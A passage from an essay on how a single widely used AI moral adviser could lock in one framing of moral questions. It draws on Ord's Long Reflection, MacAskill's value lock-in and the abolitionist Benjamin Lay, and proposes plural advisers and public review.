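A mistaken operation can't be undone for the patient, but other patients can learn from it. Some moral mistakes could last much longer if they shaped laws, institutions or the values of later generations. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that once humanity is safe from catastrophes that could destroy its future, it should spend a long period, which he calls the Long Reflection, considering what kind of future would be best. He wants humanity to avoid irreversible choices until it has thought them through.

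In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill worries about a related problem, value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that people can no longer correct it. He thinks advanced AI could make this possible. He proposes keeping many options open, with societies that try different ways of living and people who are free to argue about the results.

Both proposals depend on people discovering errors over time. A long period of reflection helps if people in different places and generations make different moral mistakes, because it gives them more opportunities to criticize one another. It helps much less if everyone reflects with the help of one adviser that always frames a question the same way. In the formula, a longer reflection increases n but may do little to reduce ρ.

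MacAskill's account of the abolition of slavery shows why it could be a problem for a more capable adviser to correct slanted descriptions. He argues that abolition was not inevitable and owed a great deal to campaigners who at first seemed extreme. One was Benjamin Lay, an 18th-century Quaker who once splashed red juice, representing blood, over slave-owning members of his church. An adviser that relied on what most of Lay's neighbours considered neutral would probably have called his language inflammatory, and might have offered them a calm discussion of property rights instead.

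A course on framing could have gone wrong in the same way, by teaching students to discount Lay's appeals to emotion. An adviser could also have helped the case against slavery, by accurately describing life on a plantation to people who had never seen one, or by asking owners how they would judge the trade if their own children were for sale. A capable adviser could speed up moral progress by finding considerations that people have overlooked. But it could also settle a question by always describing it in one way, which is especially dangerous because moral questions often have no neutral description that it could use instead.

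MacAskill recognizes a tension in keeping options open, because people may have to protect certain institutions now to prevent other things from becoming fixed. For AI advice, these institutions might include a choice of independent advisers, public records of how each describes disputed moral questions, and regular reviews of any mandate by people who can change it. None of these would settle for the heart patient's daughter whether turning off his ventilator is killing him or letting him die. But if every family's adviser had been giving the same answer for 30 years, people could at least see from the records that the answer had once been a choice, and argue about it again.
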